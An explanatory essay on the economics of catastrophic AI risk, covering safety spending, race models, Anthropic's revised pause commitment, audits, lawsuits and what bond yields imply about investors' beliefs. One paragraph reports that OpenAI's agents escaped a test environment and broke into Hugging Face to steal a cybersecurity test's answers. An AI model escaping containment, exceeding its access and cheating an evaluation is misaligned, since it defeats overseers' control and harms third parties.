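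Giving more weight to future generations raises the budget in the spending model, but in *The A.I. Dilemma* it can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only infinite wealth, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk with a *γ* of 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because the model adds up the extra years that all future people would gain by living twice as long. Few people who care about future generations would accept a 91% chance of extinction, which is a good reason to distrust the method when it relies on adding up well-being over a very long future.

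The least tested assumption is that spending on safety research lowers the risk of extinction. No one has measured how much a billion dollars would lower it, and no one can run the experiment. Some of the spending might even raise the risk, for example if a safety technique makes a dangerous model easier to sell. Few people are also qualified to do the research, so a sudden increase in funding might mostly raise their salaries. *Safety Spending at Scale*, an unsigned online analysis, argues that money is insufficient unless funders also train more researchers.

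### What the world spends on AI safety

*Safety Spending at Scale* gives the most recent estimate of worldwide spending on AI safety, $700 million to $1.25 billion in 2025. AI companies' own research accounts for $400 million to $700 million of this, philanthropists for $150 million to $250 million, governments for $100 million to $200 million, and universities for the rest. These figures are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The companies' share includes training models on people's feedback, which makes chatbots more pleasant to use as well as safer, so spending aimed at preventing a catastrophe is probably lower.

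The total has grown quickly. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, though this uses a narrower definition than the total above. Philanthropy is still expanding. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the grant adviser Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024, and another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, plans to give $100 million this year.

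Even so, actual spending is far below the recommended level. One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion, which is 230 to 410 times the estimate of worldwide spending. Jones's average of 8.1% would be more than $2 trillion a year. His percentages are probably too high, for the reasons given above, but correcting them wouldn't show that present spending is close to enough.

A much smaller increase in spending is easier to assess. If a life is valued at $10 million, an extra $1 billion is worthwhile if it prevents 100 expected deaths. Among about 340 million Americans, that means lowering the risk of extinction by 3 in 10 million, without counting people in the rest of the world or in the future. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would only need to believe that the extra money, which would double the world's safety budget for a year, would remove about one part in 30,000 of that risk. A company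 making the same calculation for its shareholders would get a far smaller benefit, because its accounts would include almost none of the value of those lives.

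## Why a company may go ahead with work it believes is dangerous

A company whose leaders fear that its work could cause extinction may still continue, because most of the harm would fall on other people and because a competitor may do the same work anyway.

### What shareholders stand to lose

Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it priced its shares, is considering an action with a 1% chance of killing everyone, such as letting a model design its own successor. The shareholders' expected financial loss is 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, as Jones does, the expected loss to about 340 million Americans is 1% × 340 million × $10 million, or $34 trillion. That is more than 2,000 times the shareholders' loss, without counting anyone abroad or in the future.

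Directors who consider only the share price should go ahead if the action would add slightly more than 1% to the company's value, which a successful new model could easily do. For Americans as a whole to gain from it, the benefits would have to exceed $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. An action worth $100 billion to the company and $1 trillion to its customers would be very profitable, but society would still be better off without it.

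Shareholders also have limited liability, which means that they can lose what their shares are worth but don't owe the company's debts. Suppose the developer's AI shuts down power grids and causes $10 trillion of damage. The victims can claim everything the company owns, but even if that fetched the full $1.5 trillion, they would bear the other $8.5 trillion themselves. The shareholders lose the same amount whether the damage is $2 trillion or $200 trillion, so they have no financial reason to pay for precautions that would only make a ruinous accident smaller. (After an extinction nobody could sue, so the limit would make no difference.)

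The owners would die too, which narrows the gap. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, so a 1% risk of death is as bad for a person as losing about 6% of lifetime consumption. Owners who lived entirely off their shares would accept the risk only if the action added about 6%, or $90 billion, to the company's value. That is six times the purely financial figure, but $34 trillion is still almost 400 times larger. Very rich owners might demand more, since extra money adds little to their lives, while those who expect AI to cure their diseases might accept less.

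Executives may also care about strangers, and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors act on that concern. But the law doesn't require them to quantify the harm, and the company never has to pay the $34 trillion.

### If a rival will build it anyway

An executive who counts the danger to strangers can still argue that stopping wouldn't remove it. Suppose two developers can each build the same system or stop. If only one builds, it earns $100 billion, and if both build, they earn $50 billion each. The chance of extinction is 1% if one builds and 1.2% if both do, because they hurry. The table shows one company's expected payoff, in billions of dollars, for different sizes of the loss it assigns to extinction.

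| | Counts $2 trillion | Counts $6 trillion | Counts $12 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this company builds | +80 | +40 | −20 |
| Only the rival builds | −20 | −60 | −120 |
| Both build | +26 | −22 | −94 |

If two companies each count $2 trillion of harm, both build and are content with the result. At $6 trillion they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by building, regardless of what the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had built. At $12 trillion, each does best by matching its rival, so both would stop if each could be sure the other had stopped.

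If the rival builds, stopping costs a company $50 billion and lowers the risk by only 0.2 percentage points. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the company values the loss from extinction at more than $25 trillion. But at $10 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so lowering the risk by even 0.2 points is worth $6.8 trillion. "They will build it anyway" is therefore a good commercial argument for continuing, but it is a good moral argument only if stopping would remove almost no risk at all or the rival is more dangerous.

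The argument has some force because there are many possible rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that racing is the best choice whatever an opponent does. It argues that racing sacrifices safety, that the prize may be smaller than supporters think, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. The table leaves out this last effect because it treats the rival's choice as fixed.

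### How a race erodes precautions

Companies usually decide how careful to be rather than whether to build at all. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice for *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

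A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", so at full enmity (*e* = 1) losing the race is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, a team that cuts its safety level slightly, by *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε* ÷ *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

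*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Teams take more care when skill matters more than risk-taking (a high *μ*), when they mind losing less, and when there are fewer of them. If *μ* is 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
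| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when competitors know each other's progress. A leader who sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. Leaders can be careful when they see that their rivals are far behind, but on average this doesn't offset the added danger of close races.

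The model assumes that the winner's first system decides the whole outcome and that precautions always slow a team down. Real companies release new AI systems several times a year, and some precautions help sell them, since a bank won't buy a system that leaks its customers' data. Armstrong and colleagues also give every team the same enmity and let the race run straight to its end point. The percentages are useful for seeing which changes make a race safer, but not as forecasts.

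There is some experimental evidence that competition can push people towards unsafe development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose it more often when they were behind, and they responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Their appetite for risk alone didn't explain their behaviour. An experiment can't reproduce the pressures of running an AI company, which could easily make the effect stronger.

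A more recent paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models how much one careful company can achieve. It considers three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. In the model, slower research leaves more time to learn how to make AI safe. If the companies race, they put half their computing power into making models more capable, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interests, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6%.

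The common rule counts only the companies' own losses, so even selfish companies would want to slow down together. Acting separately, each would require a cut in danger 33 times as large as the common rule does before accepting another month's delay. Most of the difference comes from the fear of losing the lead, and a smaller part comes from each company counting only a third of the danger it adds.

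If one company alone slows to the common pace, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls by 18 percentage points, to 57%. Gan emphasises that this is just 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves, but it is still substantial. If the model is even roughly right, a company can't excuse itself by saying that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

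The numbers are illustrative, however. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model can't reproduce the assumed racing speed if the risk at full speed is below about 12%. When Gan sets that risk at 25%, the fear of losing the lead accounts for less than half of the extra danger from racing, averaged over two ways of calculating it.

### Would a careful leader make the race safer?

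Some developers argue that if others will build dangerous AI anyway, a careful company should be among the leaders, where it can study the most capable models, show that precautions are practical, and influence the rules. Suppose a careless developer is certain to win the race and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. If a careful developer with a 5% chance enters and is equally likely to win, the overall risk falls to 12.5%. But if the extra competition makes both hurry, raising the careful developer's chance of causing a disaster to 15% and the careless developer's to 30%, the overall risk rises to 22.5%.

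Some evidence supports Anthropic's argument. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and that 11 others have since adopted similar ones. These frameworks also influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. But copying a document costs much less than delaying a product, so the frameworks are weak evidence that competitors became safer.

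The models give reasons to doubt the careful-leader argument, though they don't test it directly. Armstrong and colleagues find that an extra team usually adds danger. In Gan's main results, the risk is 53% with two companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. But in both models the extra teams have the same motives as the others. Gan also calculates the risk with one careful company, but that company slows down and gives up the lead. The experiment suggests that a careful company that pulls ahead may also prompt the companies behind it to take more risks.

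A lead over competitors makes the world safer only if the company eventually uses it to work on safety. Anthropic promises to do this in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Because a delay shrinks the lead, the promise may lapse before the safety work is finished.

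### Anthropic's pause commitment

In the first version of that policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if its models became dangerously capable before it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with a list of steps it would take regardless of competitors and a stricter list it recommended to the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors continued (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

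Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high. Second, the US government had become less interested in regulating AI safety. Third, no single company could provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers. Anthropic adds in the policy that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

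According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment was never absolute, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach the same threshold. They add that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the commitment was binding.

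Williams and Freund, who write for the research centre GovAI, disliked Anthropic's policy change at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company probably wouldn't have kept. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that it mostly judges its own progress. They also argue that a company that blames competition should campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone.

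The most important change is that Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals had none. A company in the last column of the first table should take the new approach if it expects its rival to build. In April Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but a company doesn't need a policy to allow that.

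The difference between the old policy and the February version mattered within nine months, when Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It priced its shares eight days later. Under the old policy, it would have had to strengthen its safeguards, pause, or rely on the footnote. Under the February version, its own plan at this threshold is to do security research, monitor its internal work more closely, test its models' alignment and publish reports.

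### Calls for a slowdown before the share sales

On 4 June 2026, a week after filing confidentially for its share sale, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the company expected to take part if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A credible pause would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, a way to check that they had stopped, and agreement on what would start and end the pause. Training a new model would be far easier to hide than missile silos. They argued that a pause by one company would mainly change which company was ahead.

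OpenAI's leaders made a similar call that month, proposing an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown "when needed", but in the same statement OpenAI listed building an automated AI researcher among its three main goals. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) notes that both companies released their most powerful models and filed for share sales in the same fortnight.

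Nolan reports that some observers suspected Anthropic of creating excitement before its share sale. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused it of seeking regulation to hold back its rivals, which Anthropic denies. A general pause would help whichever company was ahead keep its place, and Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI developer. But Gan's model also predicts calls for a pause from companies that fear a catastrophe and expect to lose by stopping alone. A company that offers to stop if everyone else does gives up nothing until others accept, so the offer can't show whether the company is sincere.

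In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for a slowdown, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signers said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further and argued that companies should slow down voluntarily until the industry had safety standards (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*, 2026).

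OpenAI had already shown that a company can stop briefly on its own. In July its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI also shut its researchers out of the unreleased model involved. This is better evidence of concern than a conditional offer, but a short pause after an embarrassing accident is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. Anthropic's $895 billion of computing commitments would make a long pause extremely expensive.

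### Insurance

Insurance can turn a possible future disaster into a cost that a company pays now. If a developer buys $10 billion of cover against an accident with a 1% chance each year, the insurer has to charge at least $100 million a year to break even. If better monitoring would halve the risk, the premium can fall by $50 million a year. The developer then saves money if the monitoring costs less than that, even if its directors never think about the victims. The insurer can also refuse cover until its inspectors are satisfied.

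Insurance works best when losses are small, frequent and unrelated, like car accidents. A fault in one widely used AI model could harm thousands of an insurer's customers on the same day. Partly for this reason, some insurers now exclude AI from ordinary policies. A developer without cover still has some reason to be careful, but no insurer checks its precautions.

Governments can make companies share larger losses. US law requires nuclear operators to buy insurance and to contribute, up to a limit, if an accident at any operator's reactor costs more than its insurance covers. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, which competition alone doesn't. But it would give developers no reason to reduce the risk of human extinction, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim for extinction and could sell the cover for almost nothing.

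### Lawsuits

Having to pay compensation gives a company a reason to prevent harm, as it did for the dye works. But that reason weakens once the damage exceeds what the company owns, and it disappears if the harm is extinction.

Courts could instead charge companies more for near misses, as the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed for AI. Suppose that for every 1,000 accidents of a certain kind that each do $100 million of damage, one more becomes a disaster that does $50 trillion of damage, which nobody can pay for. Adding $50 billion to the damages for each smaller accident would make companies pay the full expected cost while courts can still collect it. But judges would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that has never happened. The extra $50 billion is also 500 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times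 the compensation.

A court can order a company to stop an activity whether or not anyone could pay for the harm it might cause. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' leaders about the danger to humanity.

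A court order against all five companies would remove much of the fear that stopping means losing to an American rival. But it wouldn't bind developers in China, and it will be hard to persuade a court to halt an entire line of research because of a disputed future danger. California law also generally requires private plaintiffs in such cases to show that they have already lost money or property. Even an unsuccessful suit may discourage executives from warning about the dangers, since their warnings could be used as evidence against them.

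### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders can ask a listed company to hold a vote on a proposal, such as publishing its estimates of catastrophic risk. The result usually isn't binding, but directors may be reluctant to ignore a large vote in favor. SEC rules have required shareholders to hold their shares for one to three years before making a proposal. People who bought Anthropic shares in November will therefore have to wait, and even then they couldn't outvote the founders.

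Investors who own a little of every company have more reason to care about a disaster than those who own only the developer. If all listed US companies are worth $70 trillion, a 1% risk of losing everything gives such investors an expected loss of $700 billion, almost 50 times the developer's $15 billion. A large index fund might therefore vote for precautions that would reduce the developer's profits. But $700 billion is only about 2% of the $34 trillion in expected losses to Americans, and the same investors would benefit if AI raised profits at every other company they own.

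### Outside audits

On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on AI safety. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies have agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due a month later.

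Auditors can find problems that a company has missed or would rather not publicise, and they can do so before anyone is hurt. This gives audits an advantage over compensation, which would come too late after an extinction. But the accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the results. A company that fails an audit could legally carry on. Auditors may also be lenient towards a company that pays them. For the outside reviews in its own policy, Anthropic rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company and promises to publish their findings. However, it requires such a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information.

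The accord also places no limit on speed. In Gan's model, if audits led every racing company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies would respond by speeding up, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4%. The model doesn't measure how well audits work, so these figures are only what might happen if audits succeeded in raising safety spending.

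Audits could do more if companies used them to verify a slowdown, but Anthropic and the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" both say the world can't yet verify one. Auditors would have to measure how much computing power each company uses to make models more capable, and foreign developers would have to let them in too. The companies would also need to know that an agreement to slow down was legal, because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Reliable checks would help companies that want to stop but fear that a competitor is secretly continuing. They wouldn't persuade a company to stop if it expects to profit from the race even when everyone else joins it.

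## What bond and share prices reveal about investors' beliefs

Calculations such as Jones's cutoffs for acceptable risk need a probability of extinction, and nobody has a reliable one. Some economists try to infer one from the bond market, because interest rates reflect people's choices between saving and spending. Those choices reveal more about how likely people think extinction is than an investor's choice between Anthropic shares and government bonds, which reveals very little because both would be worthless afterwards.

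### Why growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

Suppose a saver can spend $100 today or lend it for a year. She will lend only if she values the repayment at least as much as spending the money now. The real interest rate (the rate after inflation) she requires depends on four things.

- **Impatience.** If she slightly prefers having things now, she might want $101 back.
- **Growth.** If she expects to consume 30% more next year, an extra dollar will matter less to her then. With a risk aversion of 1, it will be worth 1 ÷ 1.3, or about 77 cents, so she needs $130 back, or $131 if she is also impatient.
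- **Extinction.** If there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive next year, the repayment is useful in only nine cases out of ten. She needs $111.
- **Uncertainty.** If her consumption is equally likely to rise or fall by 20%, an extra dollar will be worth either 83 cents or $1.25 to her, which averages $1.04. She would lend even if she got back only $96, because the money might arrive when she badly needs it.

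When the numbers are small, these effects roughly add up:

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ* − ½*γ*²*v*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *γ* is risk aversion, *g* is expected growth in consumption, *δ* is the annual probability of extinction, and *v* is the variance of growth, a measure of uncertainty. In an example from Chow and colleagues, risk aversion is 1, impatience is 1% and there is no uncertainty. Growth of 1% a year then implies a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30%, their benchmark for transformative AI, implies 31%.

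With the same assumptions, a rate of 7% could mean that investors expect either 6% growth and no extinction, or 1% growth and a 5% risk of extinction every year.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Rapid growth could increase companies' profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today. Extinction would eliminate those profits. Chow and colleagues therefore prefer bonds, especially inflation-linked ones, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Using these bonds and forecasts from 89 countries, they found that real rates were higher when people expected more growth. But expected growth was nowhere near 30% in any country in their data.

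Growth might also fail to raise interest rates if people care mainly about how much they have compared with their neighbours, because becoming rich together then won't make an extra dollar less valuable. The same is true if AI keeps inventing new things worth buying. In both cases, a higher risk of extinction would still raise rates.

### What the level of interest rates can rule out

In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview from March, Halperin put the 30-year US real interest rate at 2.75%. This was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but far below what he would expect if investors believed in 30% growth. He thought markets were ruling out such growth in the near future, but not a smaller boom like the one in the late 1990s. In an online post on the same theory, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that markets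 were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years.

Bond prices are consistent with investors seeing a small chance that AI will soon make saved money worthless, either by killing everyone or by making everyone extremely rich. If they put that chance at 10%, a bond that pays out in 30 years should cost about 10% less. That discount adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the bond's annual interest rate, compared with about one point on a ten-year bond. Long-term rates have risen by 3 or 4 points since the worst of the pandemic, a rise that Halperin attributes mostly to central banks' fight against inflation, so a change of 0.35 points would be easy to miss.

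The level of interest rates is therefore good evidence that investors as a group don't regard explosive growth or extinction as nearly certain, but it is poor evidence against a 10% risk, roughly the minimum that Evan Hubinger and Neel Nanda have suggested.

### Bond yields around AI releases

A change in investors' beliefs may be easier to detect than the level of those beliefs. An event study tests whether prices move unusually around the dates when a certain kind of news arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) applies this method to US government bonds around AI model releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

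A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it pays out. When more people want to buy a bond, its price rises and its yield falls. Around the model releases, average yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of that size raises the price of a bond that pays out in twenty years by about 2%. Most of the movement began ten to fifteen trading days before a release, perhaps because outside experts sometimes test a model early.

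Bond yields move for many reasons, so the researchers checked whether chance could explain the result. In one test, they replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same years and repeated this 5,000 times. In another, they kept the release dates but shifted the yield data forwards or backwards in time by up to 199 trading days. The second test allows for AI companies timing their releases in response to one another, but it needs data from long after each release, so it could use only 22 of the 30 dates.

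They also separated good news about AI progress from bad. People on the forecasting website Metaculus predict when a "general" AI system will arrive, defined for this question as one that can pass a demanding conversation test, control robots and answer difficult exam questions. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table shows p-values, corrected for the number of bonds tested. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if AI releases had no effect.

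| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted yields, 15 days either side | Shifted yields, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is strongest for good news and the shorter period. Over that period, releases that brought the forecast forward the most also tended to come with the largest falls in yields. Over the longer period, this relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

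A few unusual events don't explain the results. Yields still fell around good news when the researchers left out any one, two or three release dates, such as the one in March 2023 that came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, though some of these results were no longer statistically significant. The effect on longer-term bonds also remained after adjusting for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. But 30 dates is a small sample, and 16 of them fall in 2025, when the periods around different releases overlap heavily.

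### What a fall in yields could mean

According to the formula, better AI should raise yields, whether it brings growth or extinction, but yields fell. If the formula is right, investors responded to good news about AI by expecting less growth, by thinking extreme outcomes less likely, or by becoming more uncertain.

Andrews and Farboodi use a simplified model to separate these explanations. Greater uncertainty should lower interest rates more for periods further in the future, because uncertainty about growth accumulates. They found almost no such pattern. Rates for periods more than ten years ahead all fell by about the same amount, 0.098 percentage points for the average release.

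If expected growth explains all of the fall in yields and *γ* is 2, investors must have lowered their forecast of annual growth by 0.098 ÷ 2 = 0.049 percentage points. If extreme outcomes explain all of it, investors must have lowered the annual probability they assign to them by 0.098 points. Both could also have contributed, for example if investors lowered their growth forecast by 0.0245 points and the probability by 0.049 points. An extreme outcome can be either extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters, so the same fall in yields could mean that investors had become less afraid or less hopeful.

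The totals are hard to believe. Over 30 releases, they come to 1.47 percentage points less growth or 2.93 points less annual probability of an extreme outcome. A probability can't fall below zero, so in the second case investors must have started with an annual probability of at least 2.93%, or about 26% over a decade, unless other news kept pushing their estimate back up. Very few investors can have thought that in 2022.

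Price changes in ordinary and inflation-linked bonds are also evidence against extreme outcomes as the full explanation. Both kinds of bond would be worthless after human extinction, so if only the risk of extinction had changed, the prices of an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that pay out on the same day should have changed by the same proportion. At long maturities, ordinary bonds gained more, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation.

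The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI*, appeared in July 2025 and covered releases in 2023 and 2024. Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the results mainly as signs of lower expected growth or a lower chance of extreme outcomes. The 2026 version adds a year of releases, uses a method that allows for overlapping periods, and gives much more weight to other explanations. The total fall in the probability of an extreme outcome is still about 3 percentage points, but it is spread over many more releases, so the estimated effect of each one is smaller.

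### Other reasons why yields might fall

Good news about AI could lower yields if the people who buy bonds don't expect to share in the gains. In an economy with one shareholder and one worker, AI might raise the shareholder's consumption from $100,000 to $180,000 and cut the worker's from $60,000 to $48,000. Total consumption grows by more than 40%, but the worker expects to be poorer, so she wants to save. With a *γ* of 1, she would lend $100 even if she got back only $80. Interest rates can then fall, unless the shareholder can easily borrow against his future gains, which would push rates back up.

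The economist Caleb Maresca has built a detailed model of this kind, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, as AI automates most work, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%.

A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had reached almost the opposite result. In that model, the households that own the most capital when transformative AI arrives control the most AI labour. Households therefore try to accumulate capital beforehand, and bonds must pay much more to compete with it. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this race for wealth. Both models assume that AI takes income away from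 workers, so the direction in which interest rates should move also depends on what people can do to protect themselves.

Another explanation is a savings glut. If AI makes rich households richer, they will probably save much of the gain, and some of it will go into government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi attribute this argument to the economist Ricardo Caballero. It is more optimistic than Maresca's because it doesn't depend on anyone becoming poorer.

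Faster growth might also make government debt safer. Lustig, Kung and Paron point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that tax revenue rises with the economy while much government spending doesn't. By official US estimates, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion of revenue but saves only $43 billion of mandatory spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and, if investors fully took this into account, lower yields by about 0.7 points.

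In the 2025 data, ten-year yields fell by 0.066 percentage points in the three days around a release. To explain that fall, investors would only have to expect about 0.01 percentage points of extra growth per release, which is much more plausible than a large fall in the risk of extinction. However, tax revenue might not keep up with growth if AI shifted income from wages to more lightly taxed capital, and Congress might spend any windfall on tax cuts. The price of insurance against a US government default also barely moved around most releases, as Andrews and Farboodi note. It should have fallen if investors thought the debt had become safer.

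None of these explanations obviously accounts for why yields didn't rise after bad news. The "bad" releases may not have been bad news. The probability on another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the "bad" releases and 1.3 points around the "good" ones. Investors may have been less impressed by some releases than by others.

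Some professional investors favour explanations unrelated to extinction. PIMCO, a large bond manager, suggests in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that AI could lower interest rates over the medium term, even if it eventually raises growth, because people save as a precaution and government finances improve.

### The opposite result for open-weight models

Most of the models in these studies are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computers. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) examined 24 closed and 23 open models released between late 2022 and August 2025.

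Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points between fifteen trading days before the release of a closed AI model and fifteen trading days after it. They rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open releases. The difference between the two groups was very unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise around open releases was less certain, and in some checks it was hard to distinguish from the general trend. When Björkegren combined all 47 models, the effect on yields was close to zero.

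This makes the implausible totals in the earlier study less of a problem, because the effects of open and closed releases may largely cancel out. It also makes the pattern harder to explain as a response to better technology, because open and closed models work in much the same way and Björkegren found no meaningful difference by how capable a model was or how it changed Metaculus forecasts. The Metaculus result conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's split between good and bad news, possibly because Björkegren's sample includes many more open models.

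Investors might think that open models make extinction more likely because users can remove the safeguards, and the formula predicts that this belief would raise yields. Yields could also rise if many ordinary companies build products on open models and borrow to buy computers and hire engineers. Or open models might spread the gains from AI beyond a few technology companies, which would reduce workers' need to save as a precaution. Björkegren doesn't choose between these explanations and accepts that the timing could be a coincidence.

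AI news doesn't explain why US interest rates have risen this decade. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the "natural" real interest rate, the level expected once temporary shocks have passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But when they added up the changes in their four estimates over the three days around each piece of AI news, the totals were declines of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. These declines are hard to reconcile with the view that today's higher rates show investors preparing for an AI boom or for extinction.

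### AI shares as insurance against AI

People usually buy AI shares because they expect AI companies to make a lot of money. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) suggests that some buyers may also be protecting themselves. If a claims handler loses her income to AI, her AI shares will probably rise and make up part of the loss.

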